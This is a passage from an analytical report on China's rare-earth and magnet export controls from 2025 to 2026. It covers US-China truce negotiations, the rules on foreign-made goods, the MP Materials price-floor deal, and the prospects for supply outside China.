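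General licences reduced the paperwork from December 2025, after the Trump-Xi meeting in Busan. JL Mag got them for nearly all its clients, and two rivals, Ningbo Yunsheng and Beijing Zhong Ke San Huan, got them for some, according to the Reuters report *China Issues First Batch of Expanded Rare-Earth Licenses*. According to Caixin Global (2025), Ford said its Chinese supplier was also among the first recipients. Each licence lasts a year, although Chinese law allows up to three, so customers depend on the ministry's discretion each year.

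General licences favour large, established buyers. A carmaker that orders the same magnet every month can meet the requirement for a stable trading relationship far more easily than a robot start-up. In April 2026 the European Chamber (2026) reported only marginal improvements in licensing over the previous year and said the process could still take several months.

### What Washington gave in Geneva and London

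At talks in Geneva on 10 and 11 May 2025, the United States agreed to cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% for 90 days. China cut its own from 125% to 10% and promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The US government understood this promise to cover the magnet controls. Later in May the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the minerals were not arriving as they should, according to Ford Authority.

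The April rule applied to every country, which may have helped Beijing. Chinese officials could argue that it was an ordinary security control rather than a measure against the United States. They could also comply in part by approving some licences while leaving the rule in place.

Washington responded in late May by restricting exports to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. The two sides met again in London on 9 and 10 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the resulting deal would "resolve" the rare earth restrictions, and in early July the United States lifted its May restrictions. It then let Nvidia plan new sales in China of the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April. Reuters described the H20 sales as part of the agreement.

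Washington gave up more in some concessions than in others. The 145% tariffs were also hurting American importers, so the administration had reasons unrelated to magnets to cut them. Lifting the May restrictions only restored the position before the dispute. The H20 concession is the strongest evidence of Chinese leverage, because the United States had blocked the chip on national security grounds and then relaxed the control in a trade deal.

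The deal cannot explain all of the recovery, because China had reportedly approved licences for suppliers to General Motors, Ford and Stellantis by 6 June, three days before the London talks, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures. Argus' *Ford stops factories on tight rare earths supply* (2025) reported that the ministry said on 8 June it would resume granting permits. China may have meant this as a gesture before the talks, but the first applications were also reaching the end of their normal review period.

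### Licensing under the truce

The truce after Busan paused the wider controls of October 2025, and in November 2026 China extended that pause to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The truce did not suspend the April rule, so exporters still need licences for the seven elements it covers. Sanderson expects this requirement to continue whatever happens in the trade talks, and MERICS (2025), a German institute that studies China, reached much the same view in September 2025.

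China's total magnet exports nevertheless rose 8.2% in January and February 2026, to 10,763 tonnes, while sales to the United States fell 22.5%, according to Reuters' *China's rare earth exports rise, shipments to US fall* (2026). S&P Global reported March exports of 5,238 tonnes. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, found that exports reached a record in the first half of the year, and that supplies were plentiful for most countries but restricted for the United States and Japan.

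In August 2026 the United States received 512 tonnes of rare-earth magnets from China, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The consultancy Capital Economics interpreted the drop as China slowing approvals to test the limits of the truce. But supply to Germany, which had no comparable dispute with Beijing, fell further that month, by 22%. Buyers may have ordered less because they had stocked up during the record first half. One month of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but American supply was also 22% lower over the twelve months to April 2026 than over the previous twelve, which is harder to explain by stocks alone.

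The United States also depends on Chinese magnets more than customs figures show, because many arrive inside other products. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that the country imported 451,575 electric cars in 2025, mostly from countries that make few magnets. At 1 to 2 kilograms of magnets each, those cars contained roughly 450 to 900 tonnes, or three to seven weeks of direct American purchases from China. If China refuses a licence to a manufacturer in Germany or Mexico, it could therefore also stop cars meant for the United States.

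Yttrium exports have recovered more slowly than magnet exports. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to the United States fell by about 75% in 2025 and began to recover only in March 2026. In February 2026, aerospace groups were still warning of shortages of yttrium, which is in the coatings that protect jet engines from heat. After Trump visited China in May 2026, the White House said that China would address American concerns about yttrium and several other minerals.

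### What the controls cost China

By weight, China lost about a month and a half of magnet exports. Exports were about 3,400 tonnes lower in May 2025 than a year earlier, and 2,000 tonnes lower in June. If exports in April 2024 were similar to those in May 2024, the April shortfall was about 2,100 tonnes. The total is roughly 7,500 tonnes, worth $375 million at the $50 a kilogram assumed in the earlier example.

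Much of this was only delayed. Exports in September 2025 alone were about 860 tonnes higher than a year earlier, and Sanderson concluded that the controls did little to reduce magnet exports over the full year. Some exporters will have had a harder time, since a small magnet maker without a licence could not fill orders while JL Mag was doing so.

Sales of the raw materials fell for longer. SMM estimates that exports of dysprosium and terbium were about 60% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Prices rose 34% for dysprosium oxide and 41% for terbium oxide, so revenue from both fell by nearly half. This revenue is small for China. Its exports of rare earth metals and compounds, a category that excludes magnets, were worth $82 million in October 2026, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Car exports brought in $19.7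 billion that month. Rare earth exports fell 8.7% by weight in the first ten months of the year, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026).

Estimates of the price gap between China and the rest of the world vary widely. SMM found that heavy rare earths cost 30% to 40% more abroad than in China, while the IEA found European prices around five times the Chinese level. The SMM figure may reflect what Chinese exporters charge for licensed shipments, and the IEA figure what European buyers pay when they need material quickly. If so, traders and inventory holders outside China keep most of the extra money, and Chinese producers get little compensation for their lost sales.

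In the chamber's December survey, 32% of firms were looking for other sources and 36% planned to build capacity outside China, according to Daily Sabah's *EU firms look for new suppliers amid China's export checks*. Jens Eskelund, the chamber's president, described a "profound mindset change" in April 2026, but he expected the measurable economic impact to come later (Hürriyet Daily News' *EU firms rethink China ops over rare earths curbs* (2026)). Customs data so far show no general move away from China. Record exports in 2026 mean that most buyers still order from China while they look for alternatives, and new mines and magnet plants elsewhere will take years to replace Chinese supply.

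SMM reports that Toyota and other carmakers increasingly import complete motors from China instead of magnets. This moves higher-value work from foreign factories to Chinese ones. China's controls on Japan fit the same preference for exporting finished products.

Chinese magnet makers have a separate reason to use less dysprosium, since China depends on Myanmar for much of its heavy rare earth ore. They are already reducing the amount in their magnets, although Sanderson cautions that this will take time and may reach physical limits in some uses. The April rule does not cover neodymium magnets that contain no dysprosium or terbium, so China cannot use it to withhold magnets for motors that can run on them.

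## The October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods

China's April 2025 licences covered magnets and metals leaving Chinese ports. On 9 October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce also claimed authority over some goods that foreign companies make and sell entirely outside China, if the goods contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended that rule on 7 November, three weeks before most of it was due to take effect, as part of a truce with the United States, which suspended one of its own export rules in return.

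### Six notices in one day

The ministry issued six export-control notices that day, four of them jointly with the customs administration. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describe the notices.

| Notice | What would need a licence | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Industrial diamond powder and crystals, diamond saws and grinding wheels, machines for growing diamond | 8 November 2025 |
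| No. 56 | Over 20 kinds of rare-earth processing equipment and parts, ores, separation chemicals | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium, ytterbium and products containing them | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 58 | High-performance lithium batteries, cathode and graphite anode materials, the equipment and know-how to make them | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 61 | Certain rare-earth goods that foreign companies sell from one foreign country to another | 9 October for Chinese-made goods, 1 December for foreign-made ones |
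| No. 62 | Know-how for mining, refining, magnet-making and recycling | 9 October 2025 |

The five metals in No. 57 would have raised the number of rare earths under licence to 12 of 17, still excluding neodymium and praseodymium.

The notices on equipment and know-how would have slowed efforts to build a magnet industry outside China. China had already banned exports of its separation and magnet-making technology in December 2023, under a separate catalogue. No. 62 went further by counting teaching, hiring, consulting and joint research as exports, and by barring Chinese citizens from helping a foreign rare-earth plant without a licence. A Chinese engineer who took a job at a magnet plant in Vietnam, for example, would have needed a licence.

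The ministry also put 14 foreign organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, which bars them from trading with China or investing there. One was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made. In 2023 it found that a Huawei phone contained a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, evidence that American chip controls had not stopped China from making one.

### Counting to 0.1%

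China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* uses two lists. One covers 13 metals, alloys and oxides, including dysprosium metal and terbium oxide. The other covers samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium, any "parts, components, and modules" that contain those magnets, and sputtering targets. A sputtering target is a piece of metal that a machine knocks atoms off to coat a chip with a thin film.

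A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to send goods from one foreign country to another in any of these cases:

- The goods were magnets, parts or targets made abroad, and Chinese materials among the 13 made up at least 0.1% of their value.
- Someone had made the goods abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology.
- The goods were on either list and came from China.

The technology test could have applied to a plant that used no Chinese ore. The English translation of the notice limits the test to goods that also contain Chinese rare earths, but White & Case interprets it as covering goods "regardless of whether they originate in China". Under that interpretation, a Vietnamese plant using a Chinese process to make dysprosium magnets from Australian ore would have needed permission from Beijing to export them.

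The 0.1% test divides the value of the listed Chinese materials by the value of the product. Neodymium is not one of the 13 listed materials, so it does not count, though a magnet contains far more of it than of dysprosium. The table applies the test to products with invented prices, assuming that their magnets are 4% dysprosium. It uses the dysprosium oxide prices from the electric-car example in the last section, $312 a kilogram for exports and roughly $1,090 in Europe.

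| Product | Price | Dysprosium oxide needed | Share at the export price | Share at the European price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive motor for an electric car | $1,000 | 92 g | 2.9% | 10% |
| Robot joint | $300 | 7 g | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Humanoid robot | $20,000 | 184 g | 0.29% | 1.0% |
| Electric car | $40,000 | 92 g | 0.07% | 0.25% |
| Chipmaking machine | $200 million | 4.6 kg | 0.0007% | 0.0025% |

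A German company exporting the drive motor to a car plant in Mexico would have needed a Chinese licence at either price. Even at the lower price, the motor would have had to cost more than $29,000 to fall outside the rule. Whether the complete car exceeds the threshold depends on which price the exporter uses, and the notice gives no method for choosing one.

The list covers only parts, components and modules, so it is also unclear whether a finished car or robot counts. But the notice includes a form that each seller must pass to the next buyer. The form extends the licence requirement to any independently usable product a buyer makes from the goods, if it has more than 0.1% Chinese content.

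### What a chipmaker would have needed

Finished chips are not on either list, so a Taiwanese company could have sold its chips abroad without Beijing's permission. Some accounts described the rule as broader than its text. Froman, for example, wrote that it covered any product with 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths.

Chip plants depend on the listed goods in other ways. A Japanese supplier would have needed a licence to ship a dysprosium target made from Chinese metal to Taiwan. Magnets containing dysprosium also go into lithography machines, which print patterns on chips. A whole machine would easily pass the 0.1% test, since it would need to contain about 640 kilograms of dysprosium oxide to fail. A replacement motor shipped separately would probably fail. ASML, the Dutch maker of these machines, was preparing for disruption and asking the Dutch and American governments for help, according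 to a source cited by Geopolitechs.

Taiwan's economy ministry expected "no significant impact" on its chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan says its chip fabs are safe from China's rare-earth crackdown* gives two of the ministry's reasons: TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, does not use the five newly listed metals in making wafers, and Taiwan buys most of its rare-earth products from Europe, Japan and the United States. Spare parts could still be a problem, because some of those products may contain dysprosium refined in China.

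Under the notice, officials would decide case by case whether to license goods for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials to produce either. The same applied to goods for research on AI "with potential military uses", a phrase the notice does not define. Officials would in principle refuse licences for military use. A laboratory developing AI for drones could have fallen under either rule, so officials could have delayed or refused its supplies as they liked.

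### The American rules it copied

The United States has long applied its export rules to foreign-made goods, and the Chinese notice follows the American rules closely. The *de minimis* rule covers a foreign product if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25% for sales to China. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology or machines, even if they contain no American parts. TSMC needs an American licence to sell certain advanced chips to Chinese customers because its plants use American machines.

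Washington has used these rules mainly to limit China's access to computing power. Its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, begun in October 2022, are meant to slow Chinese work on AI and modern weapons. Like China's rare-earth rules, they apply pressure where the other country is weak. The controls differ in breadth, however. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), the Chinese rules cover many ordinary commercial goods regardless of their use in national security.

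The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence, which officials often refuse. The US added 47 China-related names to the list in 2018 and a record 257 in 2024, according to a Reuters analysis in Inside Retail (2026). Listed companies could still buy through subsidiaries that were not on the list. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department closed this gap with its Affiliates Rule. Cui, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, explains that the rule restricts any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50%, such as one with two listed shareholders holding 25% each.

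China copied this as well. Under No. 61, officials would in principle refuse licences for foreign companies on China's control list or watchlist, and for subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those companies. White & Case noted in October 2025 that China had not yet published a watchlist. China has since put 20 Japanese companies on one, so the provision would affect more firms if China revived it.

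### Whether China could have enforced it

Chinese customs has no authority over goods leaving foreign ports, so the ministry relied on the form that sellers pass to buyers. The form states what percentage of the product's value is controlled Chinese rare earth, and a buyer that resells the product has to fill in a new one. Magnet makers could do this fairly easily, but a company that buys thousands of parts from hundreds of suppliers would have to find out which parts contain dysprosium and where it came from.

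Derek Scissors, a China specialist quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China may not be able to follow through*, argued that Beijing did not have the information to enforce the rule and wanted companies to supply it by applying for licences. If foreign companies had refused to apply, Chinese officials would have struggled to identify violators. A laboratory can measure the dysprosium in a magnet, but proving that a Chinese refinery produced the dysprosium is much harder.

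China does have strong leverage over companies that buy directly from it. A motor maker that ignored the rule could end up on the watchlist and lose next month's magnet supply. Companies several steps down the supply chain, or with another source of magnets, would have less to fear. The ministry would also have had to process applications for foreign-made goods. In June 2025, thousands of applications for goods leaving China were already waiting for review.

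China has made narrower demands before. After the April 2025 controls, it sent letters telling South Korean makers of transformers, batteries, medical devices and other goods not to supply American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths, according to South Korean media reports cited by Geopolitechs. In June 2026 it also forbade foreigners to supply 20 named Japanese organisations with dual-use goods of Chinese origin. Such orders are easier to enforce because officials only have to watch a few buyers. Officials would probably have enforced the full October rule just as selectively, making examples of a few companies while many others complied out of caution.

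### From a tariff threat to Busan

American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid in mid-September 2025, and the Chinese side apparently thought neither government would take new measures while talks continued. The United States issued the Affiliates Rule two weeks later, and China's ministry said it affected thousands of Chinese companies. Chinese officials then issued their package on the first working day after a national holiday. They had probably drafted much of it earlier, since six detailed notices are a lot of work for ten days, but the American rule gave them an occasion to issue it.

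President Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "critical software". He also threatened to cancel his meeting with Xi Jinping, but the two met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out what they agreed.

| Subject | China | United States |
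|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the October rules and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year |
| Tariffs | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | Cut the tariff linked to fentanyl by 10 percentage points and keep higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended |
| Shipping | Withdraw retaliation against American measures | Suspend port fees and other measures for a year |
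| Companies | End investigations of American chip companies | None listed |
| Purchases | 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year until 2028 | None listed |

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended only the six October notices, until 10 November 2026. The April rule stayed in force, so the White House was wrong to say that the general licences amounted to removing every Chinese control imposed since 2023.

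### The deadline of 10 January

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to extend the truce by two months. Bessent said they were exploring "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The two governments carried out the extension on 9 November, and China continued its suspension of the six notices until 10 January 2027. China also extended its pause on controls against 16 American organisations, although suppliers still need licences to sell them dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

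Washington took the matching step the same day, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Three days earlier, American officials had told He that China must immediately deliver the rare earths it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

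Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the meeting was friendly but left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. If Trump and Xi do not extend the truce again, the Affiliates Rule and the Chinese notices will both return. China's rule on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025. Because that date has passed, companies could have to comply as soon as the rule returns.

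### Did the threat hold back American chip controls?

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that China's October rules changed US policy. The Commerce Department had issued the rule on national security grounds, and the administration suspended it six weeks later in a trade deal. It has now been suspended for over a year. Reuters also found that the United States had slowed its additions to the Entity List since Trump returned to office, but part of that slowdown came before October. Some news outlets reported that after the London talks in June 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department to avoid new restrictions, which would be an effect of the April magnet controls.

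The United States did not agree to relax its main chip controls in the Busan deal, and it tightened them in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This limits Chinese companies' ability to rent abroad the chips they cannot buy. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China.

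The new rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the talks with China, so the rule is unlikely to have come from a department acting on its own and ignoring the truce. China still extended its pause on the gallium ban five days later.

Ren Yi, a Chinese commentator quoted by Geopolitechs, described the October package as training that would make Washington remember the pain and think twice before imposing new restrictions during talks. The evidence as of November 2026 suggests that this worked only in part. China obtained a 14-month suspension of one rule and probably some restraint on smaller measures, but it did not stop the United States from closing a large gap in its chip controls. Trump may also have had other reasons for restraint,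 such as wanting soybean sales and lower import prices.

### Did China overreach?

The opposite argument is that Beijing frightened its customers into finding other suppliers. They had already learned from the April licences that deliveries could stop. The October rule would also have given Chinese officials a say over sales between other countries, such as Germany and Mexico. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, called for faster diversification. In the week of the Busan meeting, the United States signed agreements on critical minerals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand.

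The agreements are weak evidence that the October rule caused the change, since officials had probably begun negotiating them before 9 October. The European companies looking for other sources in December had also spent most of the year waiting for April licences. China's magnet exports still reached a record in the first half of 2026, and no one can yet identify a mine or magnet plant that exists because of the October package.

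The package probably changed how investors see the risk. A company considering a new magnet plant needs to know whether buyers will still want its more expensive magnets in ten years. Until October 2025, a motor maker outside China could protect itself by holding a large stock of Chinese magnets. Under the foreign-goods rule, it would have needed a Chinese licence to export motors built from that stock. Only magnets free of Chinese materials and technology would have avoided this requirement, which gives motor makers a reason to pay extra for them.

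## Replacing Chinese rare earths and magnets

Motor makers have few sources of magnets free of Chinese materials. According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements*, mines outside China and Myanmar produce only 45% of the magnet metals needed outside those two countries. Refineries outside the two countries cover 20% of that demand, and magnet plants cover 14%. China's export licences will remain a strong threat while these shares stay low. The US government has mainly backed one company, MP Materials.

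### The deal with MP Materials

MP Materials runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, which Molycorp owned before its bankruptcy. On 10 July 2025, three months after China introduced its magnet licences, MP Materials (2025) announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War). The department bought $400 million of preferred stock and received a warrant, which lets it buy more shares at a fixed price. If it converts the stock and uses the whole warrant, it will own about 15% of the company and be the largest shareholder. The department also lent $150 million for separating heavy rare earths, and may buy up to $350 million more in stock, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Two banks offered $1 billion to finance a magnet plant called 10X.

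The most unusual part of the deal is a price floor, under which the government pays the difference when the market price falls below a set level. The floor is $110 a kilogram for ten years and covers NdPr, the mixture of neodymium and praseodymium in most strong magnets. Argus Media put the Chinese price at about $63 when the deal was announced, so the floor was about 75% higher.

Wu (2025), in *Unpacking the Department of Defense and MP Materials Critical Minerals Partnership*, explains the terms. When the market price *P* is below $110, the government pays

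payment = (110 − *P*) × *Q*,

where *Q* is the number of kilograms MP produces, including what it stockpiles or uses in its own magnets. Above $110, the government receives 30% of the excess. The table applies this to the 6,075 tonnes a year that MP plans to produce.

| Market price per kg | Government pays MP each year | Government receives each year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $425 million | nothing |
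| $60 | $304 million | nothing |
| $80 | $182 million | nothing |
| $100 | $61 million | nothing |
| $130 | nothing | $36 million |

MP has not reached that output yet, so the actual payments are smaller. In the first quarter of 2026 it sold 1,006 tonnes for about $71 a kilogram and booked another $42.3 million from the government, or about $42 a kilogram (totals from MP Materials (2026)). Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $36.6 million, so it would have made a loss on that measure without the price floor.

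By November the price had risen to about $100, and MP expected the government to pay it only about $8 a kilogram (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). On quarterly sales of 1,000 tonnes, that is $8 million. The company also reported an unexpected adjusted profit (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*). The floor costs taxpayers little at this price, but it would become expensive again if Chinese prices fell.

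A price floor on NdPr does not help a magnet plant compete with cheaper Chinese magnets, so the government also promised a buyer for everything 10X makes for ten years. The department will pay the cost of production, plus enough to guarantee MP $140 million a year in earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. If MP earns more by selling to commercial customers, the first $30 million above that goes to the government and the two sides split the rest equally. If the plant earned $200 million in a year, MP would keep $155 million and the government would get $45 million.

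Wu questions the deal's funding and its effect on competition. At least part of the funding probably comes from a defence production fund with a cap of $750 million. At a market price of $60, the price floor and the guaranteed earnings would use almost 60% of the cap, leaving less for other minerals. At $100, they would use about 27%. At either price, Congress has to keep appropriating money for a decade. Wu also knew of no competitive bidding for the deal and asked whether it would entrench a monopoly, though MP was the only American company already producing NdPr.

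### What plants outside China could make

A new magnet plant needs time before it can produce magnets that a carmaker will accept. MP's first plant, Independence in Texas, began operating in 2025, but the company did not expect to ship qualified magnets to General Motors until the last quarter of 2026. Deliveries to Apple should follow in 2027. MP's finance chief, Ryan Corbett, expected modest and possibly uneven sales until the second half of 2027, partly because customers will use up existing supplies first. The company plans to start up its 10X plant in late 2028 and says customers have already contracted for all its output.

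With both plants at full capacity, MP could make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. At the August 2026 rate, the United States buys about 6,100 tonnes a year directly from China, so on paper one company could replace all of that by around 2030. The IEA expects only about 7,000 tonnes from the two plants in 2035. Its figure for each plant is exactly 70% of planned capacity, which looks like an allowance for idle machinery or scrap. The 6,100 tonnes doesn't include the Chinese magnets inside imported cars and machines.

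MP should have enough light rare earths. By the IEA's ratios, 10,000 tonnes of magnets contain about 3,200 tonnes of rare earths, which take about 3,700 tonnes of oxide to make, not counting waste. MP produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 4,100 tonnes a year.

Other countries have the same imbalance between mines and magnet plants. The IEA's figures cover the four magnet metals outside China and Myanmar.

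| Stage | Share of local demand that current plants meet | Share in 2035 with planned expansions | Output in 2035 including announced new projects (tonnes of magnet metals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 45% | about 50% | over 50,000 |
| Refining | 20% | about 25% | under 40,000 |
| Magnets | 14% | well below 20% | about 18,000 |

The IEA expects world demand for these metals to rise by a third between 2024 and 2030, to more than 120,000 tonnes, which implies about 90,000 tonnes in 2024. About 40% of that was outside China, where demand should grow by half by 2035, to very roughly 54,000 tonnes. The mines on the list could nearly meet this demand, but the magnet plants would meet only a third of it.

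The 18,000 tonnes of metal would make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets, less than China would export in a year at its October 2025 rate. The largest new plant on the IEA's list belongs to the American company Vulcan Elements and is expected to produce 7,000 tonnes. South Korea's Star Group is adding 4,900 tonnes in Vietnam. Some of these projects may fail, and other, unannounced ones may open by then.

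One obstacle slowing the later stages is that few companies outside China can turn rare earth oxide into metal. A region can therefore have a refinery and a magnet plant but lack the step between them. USA Rare Earth has bought Less Common Metals, a British company that specializes in this step and expects to build a plant in France.

Financing is also difficult because lenders usually want a signed buyer, but buyers want to test the product before they sign. Refineries cost about $200,000 per tonne, twice as much as mines. Dissolving the ore can cost 2.5 to 10 times as much outside China, largely because of stricter environmental rules and more expensive chemicals and energy. The ore also yields large amounts of cerium and lanthanum, which sell for little, and a mine that cannot sell them earns less on its neodymium.

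The IEA estimates that countries outside China need to invest $60 billion over ten years to meet their own demand, half of it in refining. It compares this with the $6.5 trillion of yearly production that China's October 2025 rules would have put at risk. The comparison exaggerates the stakes, since the $6.5 trillion counts the full value of products that need only a few grams of magnet, and even a severe cut-off would not stop production of all of them. Even a much smaller loss would still far exceed the investment.

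### Heavy rare earths

Dysprosium and terbium are the hardest metals to replace. China and Myanmar mine about 83% of them. Myanmar alone produced over 40% in 2024, mostly from informal mines that send their ore to China. The big mines elsewhere, Mountain Pass and Mount Weld, mainly produce light rare earths.

The best sources of heavy rare earths are clays in which weathering has freed the metals from the rock. Miners wash them out with a salt solution, so clay projects need about half the capital of hard-rock mines and cost about a third as much to run. In Myanmar and southern China, miners often pump the solution straight into the hillside, which can poison groundwater. The Serra Verde mine in Brazil processes clay and sells a mixed concentrate, but its customers need a plant that can separate the metals.

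Heavy rare earths are harder to separate than light ones. Refiners stir a solution of mixed metals with an organic solvent. Some metals pass into the solvent only slightly more readily than others, so refiners have to repeat the step many times. Heavy metals can require up to 40 times as many stages as light ones. MP's chief operating officer, Michael Rosenthal, warned that even a minor disturbance can upset a separation circuit for weeks.

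MP started its first heavy rare earth circuits in 2026 and expected commercial-scale output of dysprosium and terbium in the last quarter of that year. It intends the metals mainly for its own Texas plant, so other magnet makers will gain little. If half of the 10,000 tonnes of magnets MP plans to make each year were for drive motors and contained 4% dysprosium, it would need 200 tonnes of dysprosium a year. MP has stored several hundred tons of feedstock, but dysprosium is only one of several metals in it. The company will probably have to buy heavy ore from elsewhere or make many of its magnets without dysprosium.

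Makers of samarium-cobalt magnets for missiles will wait longer. MP plans to start producing samarium in the first half of 2028.

The price floor does not cover any of these heavy metals. Their high prices outside China give investors some reason to build, but Chinese officials could remove it by approving more licences. Rosenthal said MP does not expect the current prices to last indefinitely.

### Stockpiles and price agreements

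A stockpile would protect factories while new plants start up. The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could hold stocks of 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. A year's stock of magnet metals would easily have covered the shortage of spring 2025, but it would run out long before a new refinery opened.

Governments also have to decide which form of rare earths to store. Each motor needs magnets of a particular shape and grade, so a stock of finished magnets soon stops matching what factories use. Oxide remains useful when designs change, but a country without metal and magnet plants would have to send it abroad for processing, quite possibly to China. Stockpiles therefore work best for countries such as Japan that already make magnets.

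Australia has lent Iluka Resources, a mining company, 1.65 billion Australian dollars for a rare earth refinery. In October 2025, Australia and the United States signed a critical minerals framework in which they agreed to work on price floors or similar measures. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion in public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but the IEA notes that governments have paid out considerably less than they promised.

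Car buyers would hardly notice the extra cost of supply from outside China. The IEA found that tripling the price of rare earths would raise the price of a car by only 0.1%. But the same increase would make magnets about 80% more expensive to produce, and a magnet maker would lose orders if its competitors kept using Chinese metal. A law requiring every carmaker to buy some magnets from outside China would spread the cost among them, and the IEA suggests rules of this kind.

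### Magnets and motors that need less

Magnet makers can use less dysprosium without making a magnet less resistant to heat. In a process called grain boundary diffusion, they coat the finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it. The metal seeps along the boundaries between the crystal grains, where demagnetisation tends to start, and little of it enters the grains. But only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price, and patents cover much of the method.

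Manufacturers can also avoid rare earths altogether. Some electric cars use motors that create the magnetic field with current in copper coils, and cheap iron-based ferrite magnets work where weight matters little. Both choices generally make a motor heavier or less efficient, and an electric car with a less efficient motor needs a bigger battery. The IEA calculates that 1 to 2 kilograms of rare earths in a motor can save 60 to 80 kilograms of lithium, nickel and cobalt. China is also the largest refiner of lithium and cobalt, so a carmaker that gives up rare earth magnets may rely on Chinese suppliers for battery metals instead.

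Recycling will help later. By 2050 it could reduce the need for mined magnet metals by 35%, but 25 of those 35 percentage points would come from factory scrap, which mostly arises in China, where factories make the magnets. Old electric cars outside China should yield about 4,000 tonnes of these metals a year by 2040 and more than 12,000 by 2050.

### Withholding know-how

China's December 2023 ban on technology exports covers rare earth extraction, separation and smelting, according to Krishnan, a trade journalist. The IEA says it also covers casting magnet alloys and pressing and coating magnets. Foreign companies can still buy Chinese magnets with a licence, but not the knowledge they would need to compete with Chinese magnet makers.

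Equipment is scarce as well, especially the furnaces that cast alloy, the cells that turn oxide into metal and the presses that align a magnet's powder. China's October 2025 rules would have put more of this equipment under licence. Some knowledge is also hard to buy, such as which adjustments let a plant meet a customer's specification every time.

China has reportedly restricted specialists too. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the commerce ministry had asked rare earth companies for lists of their technical staff, and that some experts had been made to hand over their passports.

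In a related case from another industry, Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had sent home more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians from its Indian factories. Chinese officials had earlier urged regulators and local governments, without a written order, to discourage exports of equipment and technology to India and Southeast Asia. One of Bloomberg's sources expected the production lines to become less efficient but the phones to be as good as before, in which case the withdrawal mostly raised Foxconn's costs. Skilled staff would matter more in a new magnet industry. India has the world's third-largest rare earth reserves, but the IEA expects the country's main mining project to add only 2,000 tonnes a year by 2035.

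These restrictions probably delay newcomers without stopping them, because other countries also know how to make magnets. Japan made nearly half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005 and still specialises in the most demanding grades. Refineries in France and Estonia use nitric acid, while Chinese ones mostly use hydrochloric acid. MP has a working heavy rare earth circuit less than three years after the ban. It is hard to say how much sooner these companies would have moved with Chinese help, since they also lacked money and customers. Still, the technology ban is the control in this field most clearly aimed at slowing rivals' learning, while the magnet licences mainly interrupt production.

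### How long the leverage lasts

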